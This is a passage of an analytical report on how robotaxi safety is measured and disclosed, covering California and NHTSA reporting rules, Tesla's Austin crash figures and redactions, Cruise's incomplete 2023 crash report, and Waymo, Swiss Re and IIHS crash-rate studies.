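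It doesn't count as an incident when a robotaxi runs a red light without crashing, and it didn't count when Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin without hitting a child. If a passenger breaks a wrist because the car brakes suddenly, that doesn't count either unless the braking causes a collision.

Under California's new rules, police officers have been able since July 2026 to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car or gives it to the company's staff. The company then has 72 hours to send it to the state, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The state therefore depends on the company to hand over the evidence against itself. According to the California State Assembly briefing, the notice also carries no set penalty, and it is unclear what the DMV will do with one.

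Companies must also report "immobilizations", including whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, stopped on rail tracks or got in the way at the scene of an emergency. A stop counts as an immobilization only if the car is in a traffic lane, can't continue, and a person has to collect it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. A robotaxi that blocks a junction for ten minutes and then drives off by itself doesn't meet the definition. Waymo's cars eventually completed their trips after the power cut, so many of the 1,593 stops may not count.

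**Remote help** mostly falls outside both sets of rules. California distinguishes a remote driver, who steers or brakes from elsewhere, from a remote assistant, who gives the car advice or a new goal. If a car's software can't work out how to proceed and an assistant gets the car moving again, the event is neither an immobilization nor a crash, and neither California nor NHTSA routinely requires the company to report it. A company could therefore have very few incidents because its cars drive well or because it employs many attentive assistants.

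Near misses are difficult to define, so California counts hard braking instead. A company must report when a car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph). The rule applies only to test vehicles on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, so it leaves out every car in commercial service and most residential streets.

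California has also stopped collecting its best-known non-crash measure, the "disengagement", which counted each time a test car left automated mode because the technology failed or safety required it. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that these reports included routine and precautionary takeovers and gave no meaningful insight into safety. The argument is decent, because a company that told its test drivers to take over early would look worse than a reckless one. Companies now report only the cases where a driver took over because of a "system failure", meaning a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably. This gives companies more room for judgment. If a driver grabs the wheel because the car is about to make a bad turn, the company has to decide whether the system malfunctioned or just drove badly.

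### A worked example: Tesla in Austin

Tesla began carrying passengers in robotaxis in Austin in June 2025. In February 2026 Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, counted 14 crashes in Tesla's federal reports and estimated that the cars had driven about 800,000 miles by mid-January. That works out to about one crash per 57,000 miles.

According to Tesla's own safety figures, the average American driver has one minor collision per 229,000 miles, which would make the robotaxis' crash rate four times as high. Against another common benchmark, one crash per 500,000 miles, their rate was nearly nine times as high. Both ratios are based on the same fleet and the same 14 crashes, so at least one of them must be misleading.

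The 500,000-mile benchmark is the total miles Americans drive divided by the number of crashes police record. It has two problems when compared with a count of robotaxis that crashed. First, it counts crashes, and most crashes involve more than one vehicle. If the average is 1.75 vehicles per crash, a typical vehicle is in a police-recorded crash about once every 286,000 miles, which is the right figure to compare. Second, police never hear about many minor crashes, whereas Tesla has to report even a scrape with a bollard. If police miss half of all crashes, the human figure falls further, to one per 143,000 miles.

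| Human benchmark | Miles per crash | Tesla's rate compared with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Police-recorded crashes | 500,000 | 8.8 times |
| The same, counted per vehicle | 286,000 | 5 times |
| Tesla's figure for minor collisions | 229,000 | 4 times |
| Police-recorded crashes per vehicle, if police miss half | 143,000 | 2.5 times |

Tesla's 229,000-mile figure is closer to a like-for-like comparison because it is meant to cover minor collisions, but the collisions it counts still differ from the crashes that NHTSA requires companies to report. Tesla publishes the figure to show that its driver assistance software beats human drivers, so it had no obvious reason to make humans look better than they are.

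The mileage is also uncertain. Tesla doesn't report it to NHTSA, so Electrek started from a company chart that showed about 700,000 paid miles through November 2025 and assumed the fleet kept growing. If the cars also drove many miles without a paying passenger, the true crash rate is lower than Electrek's estimate.

Fourteen crashes are also too few to give a precise rate. They are consistent with a long-run rate anywhere from about one crash per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000. Even the lowest rate in that range would be about twice the rate in Tesla's benchmark.

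Some differences remain whichever benchmark in the table is used. The human figures include motorway driving, which has fewer crashes per mile than the city streets where Tesla's robotaxis operate, so the robotaxis look worse than they are. But Tesla employees rode as safety monitors for nearly all of the robotaxis' miles and could step in, which makes the software look better than it is. Tesla has also withheld the written descriptions of its crashes, so outsiders often can't tell who was at fault.

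Tesla's cars probably crashed more often per mile than the average American driver. It is unclear how much of that gap would remain in a comparison with human drivers on the same streets, and neither the "four times" nor the "nine times" figure is very reliable.

Tesla first logged one of the 14 crashes, from July 2025, as property damage only, then months later updated the report to show that somebody had gone to hospital. The change may be innocent, since the order requires quick reports and injuries can come to light later. But anyone who used the earlier version of the data would have missed an injury that belongs in the most serious category.

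### Recording harm before deciding who caused it

Clinical trials deal with this by separating what happened to the patient from whether the treatment caused it. Under ICH E2A, an international guideline from 1994, an adverse event is any unwelcome medical event in a patient who received the treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. The event is serious if it kills the patient, threatens their life, puts them in hospital, causes lasting disability or leads to a birth defect. A patient in a trial of a headache pill who is hit by a bus and spends a week in hospital has had a serious adverse event.

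Medical trials record every harm a patient suffers, even one that seems unrelated to the treatment, such as being hit by a bus. Doctors who believe in a treatment tend to find other explanations when their patients get worse. If they record only the harms they blame on the treatment, an unexpected side effect can go unnoticed for years. In a randomised trial, unrelated harms should be about as common in the comparison group. Suppose 30 of 4,000 patients with the treatment go to hospital, and 31 of 4,000 without it. These figures show that the treatment isn't sending people to hospital in large numbers, and nobody has to decide which of the 30 cases it caused. Investigators also judge the cause of each event, but only after recording it.

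The Standing General Order likewise requires a company to report any crash that sends somebody to hospital, no matter whose fault it was. For minor crashes, since the 2025 amendment, whether the company has to report depends partly on who hit whom. Robotaxis also have no comparison group, which is why much of the argument about Tesla is about benchmarks.

Other pilots leave more of the grading to the people running them. Penda audited the safety of AI Consult, and the Government Digital Service marked GOV.UK Chat's answers. Even under NHTSA's order, the company estimates whether the damage will exceed $1,000. Utah sorts problems in its AI prescription pilot into risk categories, and how well that works depends on who does the sorting.

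The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition covers much more than crashes, because a system can breach someone's rights without physically injuring them. But it requires a causal link between the system and the harm, and the system's provider looks for that link. The provider must report once it establishes a link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in most cases no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. A company that sincerely believes its system didn't cause the harm may therefore report nothing.

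The duty isn't in practical effect yet either. It applies to "high-risk" systems, and an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for those (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on December 2, 2027, for uses the Act lists, such as deciding who gets public benefits, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Road vehicles will mostly stay outside the Act because they have their own legislation, and makers of medical devices will report physical harm under existing device rules.

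A government chatbot that only answers questions would probably not count as high-risk, so its operator would have to write its own definition of an incident. Neither the Government Digital Service nor New York City appears to have published one, and definitions for other government chatbots are hard to find. The closest thing is the standard GOV.UK Chat's team uses to decide whether an answer is accurate, but that is a process measure in which a wrong opening time counts the same as a wrong deadline for claiming a benefit.

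A better definition might count the cases where somebody acted on a wrong answer and lost money or missed a deadline. To count these cases, the team would have to ask users some weeks later what they did, because marking the answers wouldn't show who acted on them. Even then, many users might not yet know that the answer was wrong.

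## What must operators disclose, and what can they withhold?

The Standing General Order lets a company mark three parts of a crash report as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the narrative (a short written account of what happened). NHTSA sees the full report but removes the marked parts from the file it publishes each month. NHTSA explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that federal law stops it from sharing confidential material even with state governments.

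### Tesla's 17 robotaxi crashes

For most of a year, Tesla marked the narrative of every robotaxi crash as confidential. Waymo, Zoox, Avride and May Mobility, which also run automated vehicles in the US, published theirs. In May 2026 Tesla refiled its old reports without the confidentiality claim, and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reviewed them all. The crashes happened in Austin between July 2025 and March 2026, each with a safety monitor in the car.

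| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla while it was stopped | 6 |
| Another vehicle hit the Tesla while it was moving slowly | 2 |
| The Tesla, driving itself, hit an object or a parked vehicle | 6 |
| A remote operator drove the Tesla into something | 2 |
| The Tesla hit a dog that ran into the road | 1 |

Much of this favours Tesla. In eight of the 17 crashes, somebody else ran into a robotaxi that was stopped or moving slowly. One of them was the July 2025 crash that Tesla first logged as property damage and later as involving a hospital visit. The robotaxi was moving forward at 2 mph in a turning lane when an SUV hit it from behind, and the safety monitor later reported pain. The real share is probably higher, because many minor bumps to stationary cars fall below the federal damage threshold.

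The six collisions with objects look worse for the software. The robotaxis hit a metal chain, a trailer hitch, an electrical pole, the bed of a parked tow truck and two kerbs, one of them after a puncture. Nobody was hurt and every collision happened below 20 mph, but a careful human driver would normally avoid most of them.

In the last two cases, a remote operator was driving. In July 2025, a robotaxi stopped and didn't continue, so the safety monitor asked for help. A remote operator took over and drove it up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph, causing a minor injury. In January 2026, another remote operator drove into a construction barricade at about 9 mph. *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (O'Kane, 2026) reports that Tesla had told lawmakers a few months before the release that it allows remote driving below 10 mph, to move a stranded car without waiting for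 someone to reach it.

Electrek (2026) reported a third remote-driving crash, in Houston, that July. Tesla doesn't disclose how often remote operators take over, so outsiders can't tell whether three crashes is a lot.

The narratives help show who was at fault, but they don't settle Tesla's crash rate. Dropping the eight crashes in which someone else hit the Tesla would cut the rate by nearly half. But the human benchmarks also include crashes in which a car hit someone waiting at a red light, so dropping such crashes only for Tesla would unfairly favor Tesla.

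### Is a crash description a trade secret?

Tesla has explained its secrecy mostly in a dispute about the driver-assistance software in its customers' cars. The Washington Post sued NHTSA for crash data that Tesla had marked as confidential. Tesla replied that competitors could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, The Drive reported. According to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*, rivals could also analyse each software version and perhaps work out how many crashes involved each system.

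A federal judge largely accepted this argument, according to an April summary by Mealey's, *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). The judge found that releasing the narratives and the version data would cause competitive harm, but that NHTSA had not shown the same for data on whether the cars were in suitable conditions. In March, Tesla had also asked NHTSA to keep its data on eight reported incidents confidential, in a letter titled *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026). Tesla then released the robotaxi narratives in May, even though it had just won the legal argument for keeping narratives secret. O'Kane found no clear reason for the change.

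The new openness covers only robotaxis. For example, the narrative of a September 2026 crash in Dallas is public. A robotaxi drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and a passenger reported seeking medical care (The Machine Record, *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*). But that same month, Lambert (2026) found in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla had blacked out the narrative on 99.9% of its driver-assistance reports. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none.

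Tesla accounts for about 85% of the industry's driver-assistance reports, or nearly 4,000 crashes. Its customers probably use driver assistance for more miles than anyone else's, as Lambert also points out, so this share doesn't show that its software is worse. But it means the public can't read an account of most of the crashes in the federal file. The missing accounts include those of two fatal crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes (Popa, 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*) and one in which a car crossed a median and killed a man (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*).

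Lambert has still been identifying some of the fatal crashes by matching the city, month, vehicle, road and time in the public file to local news stories. The redactions hide Tesla's account of a crash, but they don't reliably hide that the crash happened.

Tesla conflates two kinds of competitive harm. Competitors might learn how its system works, which trade secrecy normally protects, or they and everyone else might learn how well it works. Disclosing performance could cost Tesla money, but customers and other road users have a strong claim to that information. Reporting that a car touched a metal chain at 6 mph reveals very little about the engineering. The version number is more sensitive, since a rival could use it to track Tesla's progress from one release to the next.

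The other companies' openness is good evidence against Tesla's position, because Waymo and Zoox compete in the same market and have secrets of their own. It isn't conclusive, because companies with good records lose less by publishing and disclosure might therefore harm Tesla more. But a rule that excuses companies when the truth would hurt their sales would excuse the ones the public most needs to know about. Releasing the 17 robotaxi narratives did Tesla no obvious damage and probably improved its reputation, although a rival could learn much more from 4,000 narratives about customers' cars.

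NHTSA already sees both the narratives and the version numbers. A reasonable compromise would be to publish every narrative and let companies withhold the version number from the public for a fixed period, say a year.

### The statistics Tesla does publish

While withholding these accounts, Tesla advertises how safe its driver assistance is. Its finance chief reportedly called a car using Full Self-Driving "10x safer" than a human-driven one after the Austin robotaxi launch, and Elon Musk displayed a chart claiming 85% fewer crashes. On June 16, 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine such claims, in a letter from Senator Markey's office (2026) that draws heavily on a Reuters investigation. They raised four problems with the figures:

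- Tesla counted its own crashes in which an airbag went off, but compared them with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, which include many milder ones.
- It compared its fairly new cars with the whole US fleet, which is older and has fewer safety features.
- It counted a crash as involving Full Self-Driving only if the software was on at impact or within the previous five seconds. NHTSA uses 30.
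- It relied on data that cars send automatically, which may never arrive if a bad crash destroys the equipment.

The first problem, comparing human drivers' towed crashes with Tesla's airbag crashes, is the most clear-cut. Suppose human drivers have one airbag crash and two towed crashes per million miles, and Tesla's cars have the same record. Dividing the humans' two towed crashes by Tesla's one airbag crash makes Tesla look twice as safe. According to the letter, Tesla could have avoided this mismatch by using a federal category for airbag crashes.

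The effect of the five-second window is harder to estimate. If a driver grabs the wheel eight seconds before a crash because the car is drifting out of its lane, Tesla's method leaves the crash out. But only Tesla knows how many crashes happen five to 30 seconds after the driver takes over. The letter also doesn't estimate how much of Tesla's claimed advantage would remain if Tesla fixed all four problems, and an outsider would need Tesla's data to do so.

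The senators asked NHTSA whether it had ever evaluated these claims and why it lets Tesla redact so much. They were asking about software that a human driver supervises, so even a correct figure would be weak evidence about the safety of Tesla's robotaxis.

### What Cruise left out

Tesla kept its crash narratives from the public, but NHTSA could read them. In 2023, Cruise left part of a crash out of its report to regulators.

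On the night of October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and then stopped. The robotaxi's software misclassified the collision as a side impact and started to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She was seriously injured.

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with officials, and Cruise released the firm's report in January 2024. By the time staff met regulators on October 3, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. The staff planned to play the full video and rely on it to inform the officials. Poor internet connections probably prevented some officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The California DMV maintained that the video it saw that day ended when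 the car first stopped. Cruise also gave some journalists a clip that left out the dragging.

NHTSA found that the written reports Cruise filed one day and ten days after the crash also failed to mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise had reported the crash on time, and the first impact was largely another driver's fault, but Cruise's own software was responsible for the 20 feet of dragging that the reports left out.

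Four public bodies acted against Cruise:

- California's DMV suspended its permits for driverless operation on October 24, 2023.
- The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger service, settled with Cruise for $112,500 in June 2024.
- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024.
- Federal prosecutors obtained a $500,000 criminal fine in November 2024, under an agreement in which they would drop the charge if Cruise kept to its terms.

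The fines came to about $2.1 million, compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors spent on Cruise. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. It stopped driverless operation nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business. A company deciding what to tell a regulator probably has more to fear from losing permission to operate than from fines.

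Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not show staff had intended to mislead regulators. Ten months later, in the agreement with prosecutors, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. The law firm's report is detailed and often harsh, and the public would know much less about the meetings without it. But the companies under investigation chose and paid the firm, and its finding on intent, the most damaging question, was more favorable to Cruise than what the company later admitted.

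### Why the miles are missing

NHTSA's settlement also required Cruise to report its fleet size and the miles its vehicles drove. The Standing General Order does not require any company to report either number.

Crash counts can mislead without the number of miles driven. Waymo and Zoox have reported more crashes than Tesla, as O'Kane notes, but Tesla operates at a fraction of their scale. Someone who saw only the federal crash data might conclude that Tesla was the safest of the three. NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes of automated driving systems between June 2025 and the end of the year, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). If that number rises next year, the cars may have gotten worse, or there may just be more of them.

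Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Outsiders can only estimate Tesla's, and those estimates soon start to look like facts. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) repeated Electrek's estimate for Austin under a headline that Tesla's robotaxis were crashing four times more than human drivers. California's new mileage rule doesn't cover Austin.

A federal rule may eventually require operators to report mileage. Since at least 2025, NHTSA has planned to propose a permanent version of the Standing General Order. The agency said it would consider "reporting of deployed fleet numbers and vehicle miles traveled", in a passage quoted by the law firm Honigman, but it missed the date it had set for the proposal. In May 2026 NHTSA asked for three more years of the existing order and declined to add mileage to it, though commenters such as Virginia's transport department, VDOT,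 had requested it. At the end of July the agency was still "developing a proposed rule", and its notice no longer mentioned mileage. Even if NHTSA published a proposal now, it would have to consider public comments before finalizing it, so the requirement is probably at least a year away.

NHTSA's case for leaving mileage out is partly fair. Crash reports have helped it find defects without mileage, and NHTSA says its follow-up with companies contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026. Its other objection, that reporting mileage would add to companies' work, is weak, because a robotaxi company that charges for rides surely knows how far its cars have driven.

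A single mileage total per company wouldn't be enough, because it would mix easy miles with hard ones. The senators asked for mileage along with fleet size, road type and operating conditions, which would allow a much fairer comparison.

### What a medical trial has to say in advance

Medical researchers have to enter a trial in a public registry, such as ClinicalTrials.gov in the US, before the first patient joins. The entry gives the treatment, the comparison, the planned number of patients and the primary outcome, which is the main result used to judge the trial.

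Registration makes it harder to choose the outcome after seeing the data. Suppose a treatment does nothing and researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one looks like a success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the researchers named one outcome in advance, the chance of a false positive on that outcome is still 5%.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers large publicly funded heart trials in the US. Before 2000, when registration became standard for these trials, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of 25 afterwards. Treatments and trial methods also changed over the period, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

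Registration doesn't stop researchers from changing outcomes, and it helps only if somebody compares the paper with the registry. *COMPare* (Goldacre et al., 2019) made this comparison for 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that 58 had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. Registration also doesn't ensure that researchers choose a good outcome. A team can register a process measure and report it faithfully without showing whether patients were any safer.

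Robotaxi companies have no such duty. If Tesla had registered a plan to compare its airbag crashes with the federal airbag figures before collecting the data, a later switch to towed crashes would have been easy to spot.

Leading journals ask authors to list their relevant payments, jobs and shareholdings in a competing-interest statement. The statement for the later Kenyan trial, for example, shows that two authors hold stock options in the clinic company. These statements make it harder to pass off a company's own study as an outsider's, but they depend on authors being honest. In 2018 José Baselga, the chief medical officer of a leading New York cancer hospital, resigned after reporters found that he had failed to disclose millions of dollars of industry payments in journal articles. The reporters could find the payments because US law makes drug and device companies publish what they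 pay doctors. AI companies don't have to publish their payments to outside evaluators in the same way.

CONSORT-AI covers what goes into the final paper. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues published it in 2020 as an extension of CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials. It adds 14 items, which ask researchers to:

- name the version of the algorithm they used
- say how they selected and handled the data that went into it
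- explain how people used its output
- describe any analysis of its errors, or justify not having one
- state whether others can get access to the system or its code

With these details, a reader can tell whether the product on sale is the one the researchers tested. They include the version number, which Tesla treats as a trade secret. CONSORT-AI is less strict about code, which a company may keep private as long as the paper says so.

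The CONSORT-AI checklist does more to prevent vague papers than bad trials, because a company can describe a weak comparison in full detail. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI reporting guidelines* (Martindale and colleagues, 2024) examined 65 trials. The typical trial met 90% of the items, but papers often left out the algorithm version. The checklist also depends on journals to enforce it, and only three of the 52 journals endorsed or required it. It applies only to randomised trials, so a robotaxi company or a government chatbot team wouldn't normally use it.

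### Registering a real-world test in the EU

Article 60 of the EU's AI Act resembles trial registration. It covers companies that want to test certain high-risk AI systems, such as one that helps decide who gets public benefits, on the public before putting them on the market. The company must send a testing plan to a national authority for approval. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the company can treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires explicit approval.

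The company must also enter the test in an EU database. The entry names the company, describes the system and its purpose, summarises the plan, and records whether anyone suspended or ended the test. A test can run for six months, with one extension of up to six more. Participants must usually give informed consent.

This should make it harder to drop a failed test without the authorities noticing. It helps everyone else much less, because only the authorities and the European Commission can see the entry unless the company agrees to make it public. The entry doesn't have to name a primary outcome, so a company could decide what counts as success after the test ends. Article 60 would rarely apply to pilots like Waymo's or GOV.UK Chat, which probably fall outside the Act's high-risk rules.

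## How far can robotaxi safety figures be trusted when the operator supplies them?

Waymo is the only major robotaxi company that publishes its driverless mileage, so nearly all the evidence on whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers is about Waymo. The evidence comes from three groups with different stakes. Waymo's employees published crash comparisons, Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re jointly studied insurance claims, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety did a study with no Waymo authors. All three found that Waymo's cars do much better than human drivers, but the size of the advantage depends on choices of method that are easy to miss in the headline figures.

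### Waymo's own figures

Six Waymo employees wrote *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025. They calculated Waymo's crash rate by dividing the number of crashes it reported under the Standing General Order by its mileage. For the human benchmark, they used police-reported crashes and state estimates of miles driven, limited to the same types of vehicle and road in the same places.

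Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured someone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, which were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Waymo was not significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types the researchers examined.

The paper passed peer review, and Waymo now uses the same methods on its public safety page, which covers many more miles. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

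| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

These rates work out to about 182 injury crashes where the benchmark predicts 1,023, and about three serious ones where it predicts 58.

Waymo adjusts the human figures in two ways. NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them, in effect dividing it by 0.68. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy central streets have more crashes than quiet suburbs. Both adjustments are reasonable, but they affect the results. Without the first, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

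Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even those it must report to NHTSA, because police databases don't include untouched vehicles either.

Waymo's publicity is less careful than its research. In September 2026, the company called its data "unequivocal" and announced that at least 841 people had avoided injury. That figure is the number of crashes its benchmark predicts minus the number Waymo had, assuming one injured person per crash. Without the benchmark's allowance for unreported crashes, the figure would be about 514. The allowance probably improves the estimate, but Waymo shouldn't say "at least" when changing one assumption lowers the figure by more than 300.

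Waymo also decides which results visitors see first. In June 2025 it refocused the page on the most severe outcomes, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). Injuries matter more than dents, and the comparisons for minor crashes can still be downloaded, but they are less favorable to Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a paper on the types of crash that automated vehicles have, reports that in Waymo's earlier study of 7.1 million miles, injury crashes were 80% lower than the human benchmark and police-reported crashes of all kinds were 55% lower.

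### The insurance claims study

Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, used liability claims instead of crash reports. People outside the car make these claims against the party they hold responsible. If someone drives into the back of a waiting Waymo, any claim should be against that driver, so the study comes closer than the others to measuring fault.

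Waymo's cars led to nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles, while human drivers would be expected to have 78 and 26, according to a Waymo announcement quoted by the website Human Progress. The reductions are 88% and 92%. The human baseline came from Swiss Re, which insures other insurers and had data on more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles.

With only two injury claims, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 72% to 99%, allowing for chance. Both claims were still open when Waymo announced the results. For property claims, of which there were nine, the range is about 78% to 95%.

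Because Waymo's cars are newer than the average human-driven car, the study also compared them with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Against those cars, Waymo (2024) reported reductions of 86% in property claims and 90% in injury claims. Tesla's safety statistics do not adjust for vehicle age.

Waymo described the study as robust evidence that it had "no responsibility in the vast majority" of its cars' collisions. That slightly overstates the evidence, since people with small losses don't always file claims. But this is also true of people hit by human drivers, so it doesn't obviously bias the comparison.

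Swiss Re's involvement makes the study more independent than one by Waymo alone, but not by as much as Swiss Re's name on it suggests. Engadget's *Waymo's driverless cars are apparently an insurance company's dream* describes the arrangement as a "non-paid partnership", so Waymo apparently didn't pay for the result. But four of the study's six authors had also worked on Waymo's 7.1-million-mile crash comparison. Outsiders also can't easily check the human baseline, because insurance claims data is mostly private, whereas police crash records are widely available to researchers.

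Insurers may also want robotaxi companies as customers. Waymo is setting up its insurance in Europe with Allianz Partners, part of a large German insurer, which will also help with safety research. An insurer in that position needs accurate figures for its own use, but it may be reluctant to publish ones that embarrass a client.

### How the Insurance Institute counted the crashes

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, went back to the federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and read the narratives themselves. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) supported the work and released it in July 2026 as a preprint. They narrowed down the reports in four steps:

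1. **Remove the duplicates.** The file had 1,692 records but only 977 separate incidents. Companies filed updates, and sometimes two companies reported the same crash. General Motors, for example, repeated every report that Cruise filed.
2. **Remove what doesn't belong.** They dropped 239 incidents because they happened off public roads, because a person had been driving, or because nothing that counts as a crash had happened, such as a parking barrier coming down on a car. Two more had unusable narratives, which left 736.
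3. **Judge how serious each crash was.** The researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no costly sensors and no famous name on its side. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes, "maybe" for 79 and "no" for 577. To be cautious, they combined "yes" and "maybe", which gave 159 crashes, or 22%.
4. **Keep the crashes that can be turned into a rate.** Waymo's cars accounted for 89 of the 159. In 64 of those nobody was in the driver's seat, and Waymo publishes mileage only for that kind of driving.

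Two of the three researchers had to agree on whether a crash was police-reportable, and they settled the remaining disagreements by discussion. They ignored repair costs when judging severity, because a slight bump can destroy a robotaxi's sensors and cost thousands of dollars. They always counted a crash as police-reportable if an airbag deployed, but usually didn't if someone complained of pain and then left the scene.

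The figures for human drivers come from police-reported crashes in the urban areas around Waymo's four cities in Arizona, California and Texas, and from federal estimates of the miles people drove there. Both exclude motorways because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use them at the time.

The main result is then simple arithmetic:

- Waymo had 64 crashes in 49.96 million miles, or 1.28 per million.
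- Human drivers had 900,509 in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million.
- 1.28 divided by 4.06 is 0.32, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

The 95% confidence interval for that ratio is 0.25 to 0.40, or a reduction of 60% to 75%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from Waymo's count of 64 crashes, because the human count is so much larger. The standard error for 64 crashes on a logarithmic scale is 1/√64, or 0.125. The interval runs 1.96 standard errors each way, which means dividing or multiplying 0.32 by about 1.28.

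The interval doesn't cover mistakes in judging the narratives, which were subjective and often vague. The researchers presumably also knew which company they were reading about. But the result would hold even with many errors. Waymo's driverless cars were in 372 of the 736 crashes, and the researchers judged that 308 of those 372 were not police-reportable. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 police-reportable crashes instead of 64. The researchers would have to be wrong about 139 of the 308, or 45%, to close that gap.

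The federal file also sometimes records whether the police got involved. They did in 16% of the crashes the researchers judged not reportable, 42% of the "maybe" group and 68% of the "yes" group, which suggests the sorting was sensible, though far from perfect.

With the same data, the result depends heavily on which crashes are counted. Counting all 372 would give Waymo about 7.4 crashes per million miles, nearly twice the human rate. That comparison would be unfair, because the federal reports from those years include many bumps too minor for a human driver to report, but a critic could make it using only accurate public data.

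### Results by city

The overall figure combines four quite different cities. The last column uses the Poisson distribution, the usual tool for counts of rare events, to show how much each city's result could vary by chance alone.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo per million miles | Humans per million miles | Difference | Range allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
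| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 66% to 84% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 4% to 58% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 37% to 89% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher | 87% lower to 3.7 times as high |

Austin's result means very little because it rests on two crashes. With one fewer, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% lower than the human rate instead of 3% higher. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and, by its own figures, its injury crashes there are 84% below its benchmark.

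In San Francisco, the institute and Waymo disagree about how often human drivers crash. Their benchmarks for injury crashes can be compared once Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes is removed.

| City | Waymo's human benchmark (injury crashes per million miles) | Without unreported crashes | Institute's human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
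| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles the two benchmarks are almost identical, which is good evidence that Waymo didn't inflate its own. In San Francisco, Waymo's is more than three times as high. The main reason is probably that the institute's benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its own towards the dense city streets where its cars mostly drove. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but consider the wider region a reasonable comparison.

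Waymo's approach seems more accurate here, so the institute's 35% probably understates how well the cars did in San Francisco. But that approach also makes Waymo's headline figure unusually dependent on one city. San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes expected under Waymo's benchmark, about 553 of 1,023. If Waymo used the institute's San Francisco crash rate for human drivers, still adjusted upward for unreported crashes, its overall reduction would be about 71% instead of 82%. Also removing the adjustment for unreported crashes in every city would lower the figure to 57%, which is close to a worst case but still a large reduction.

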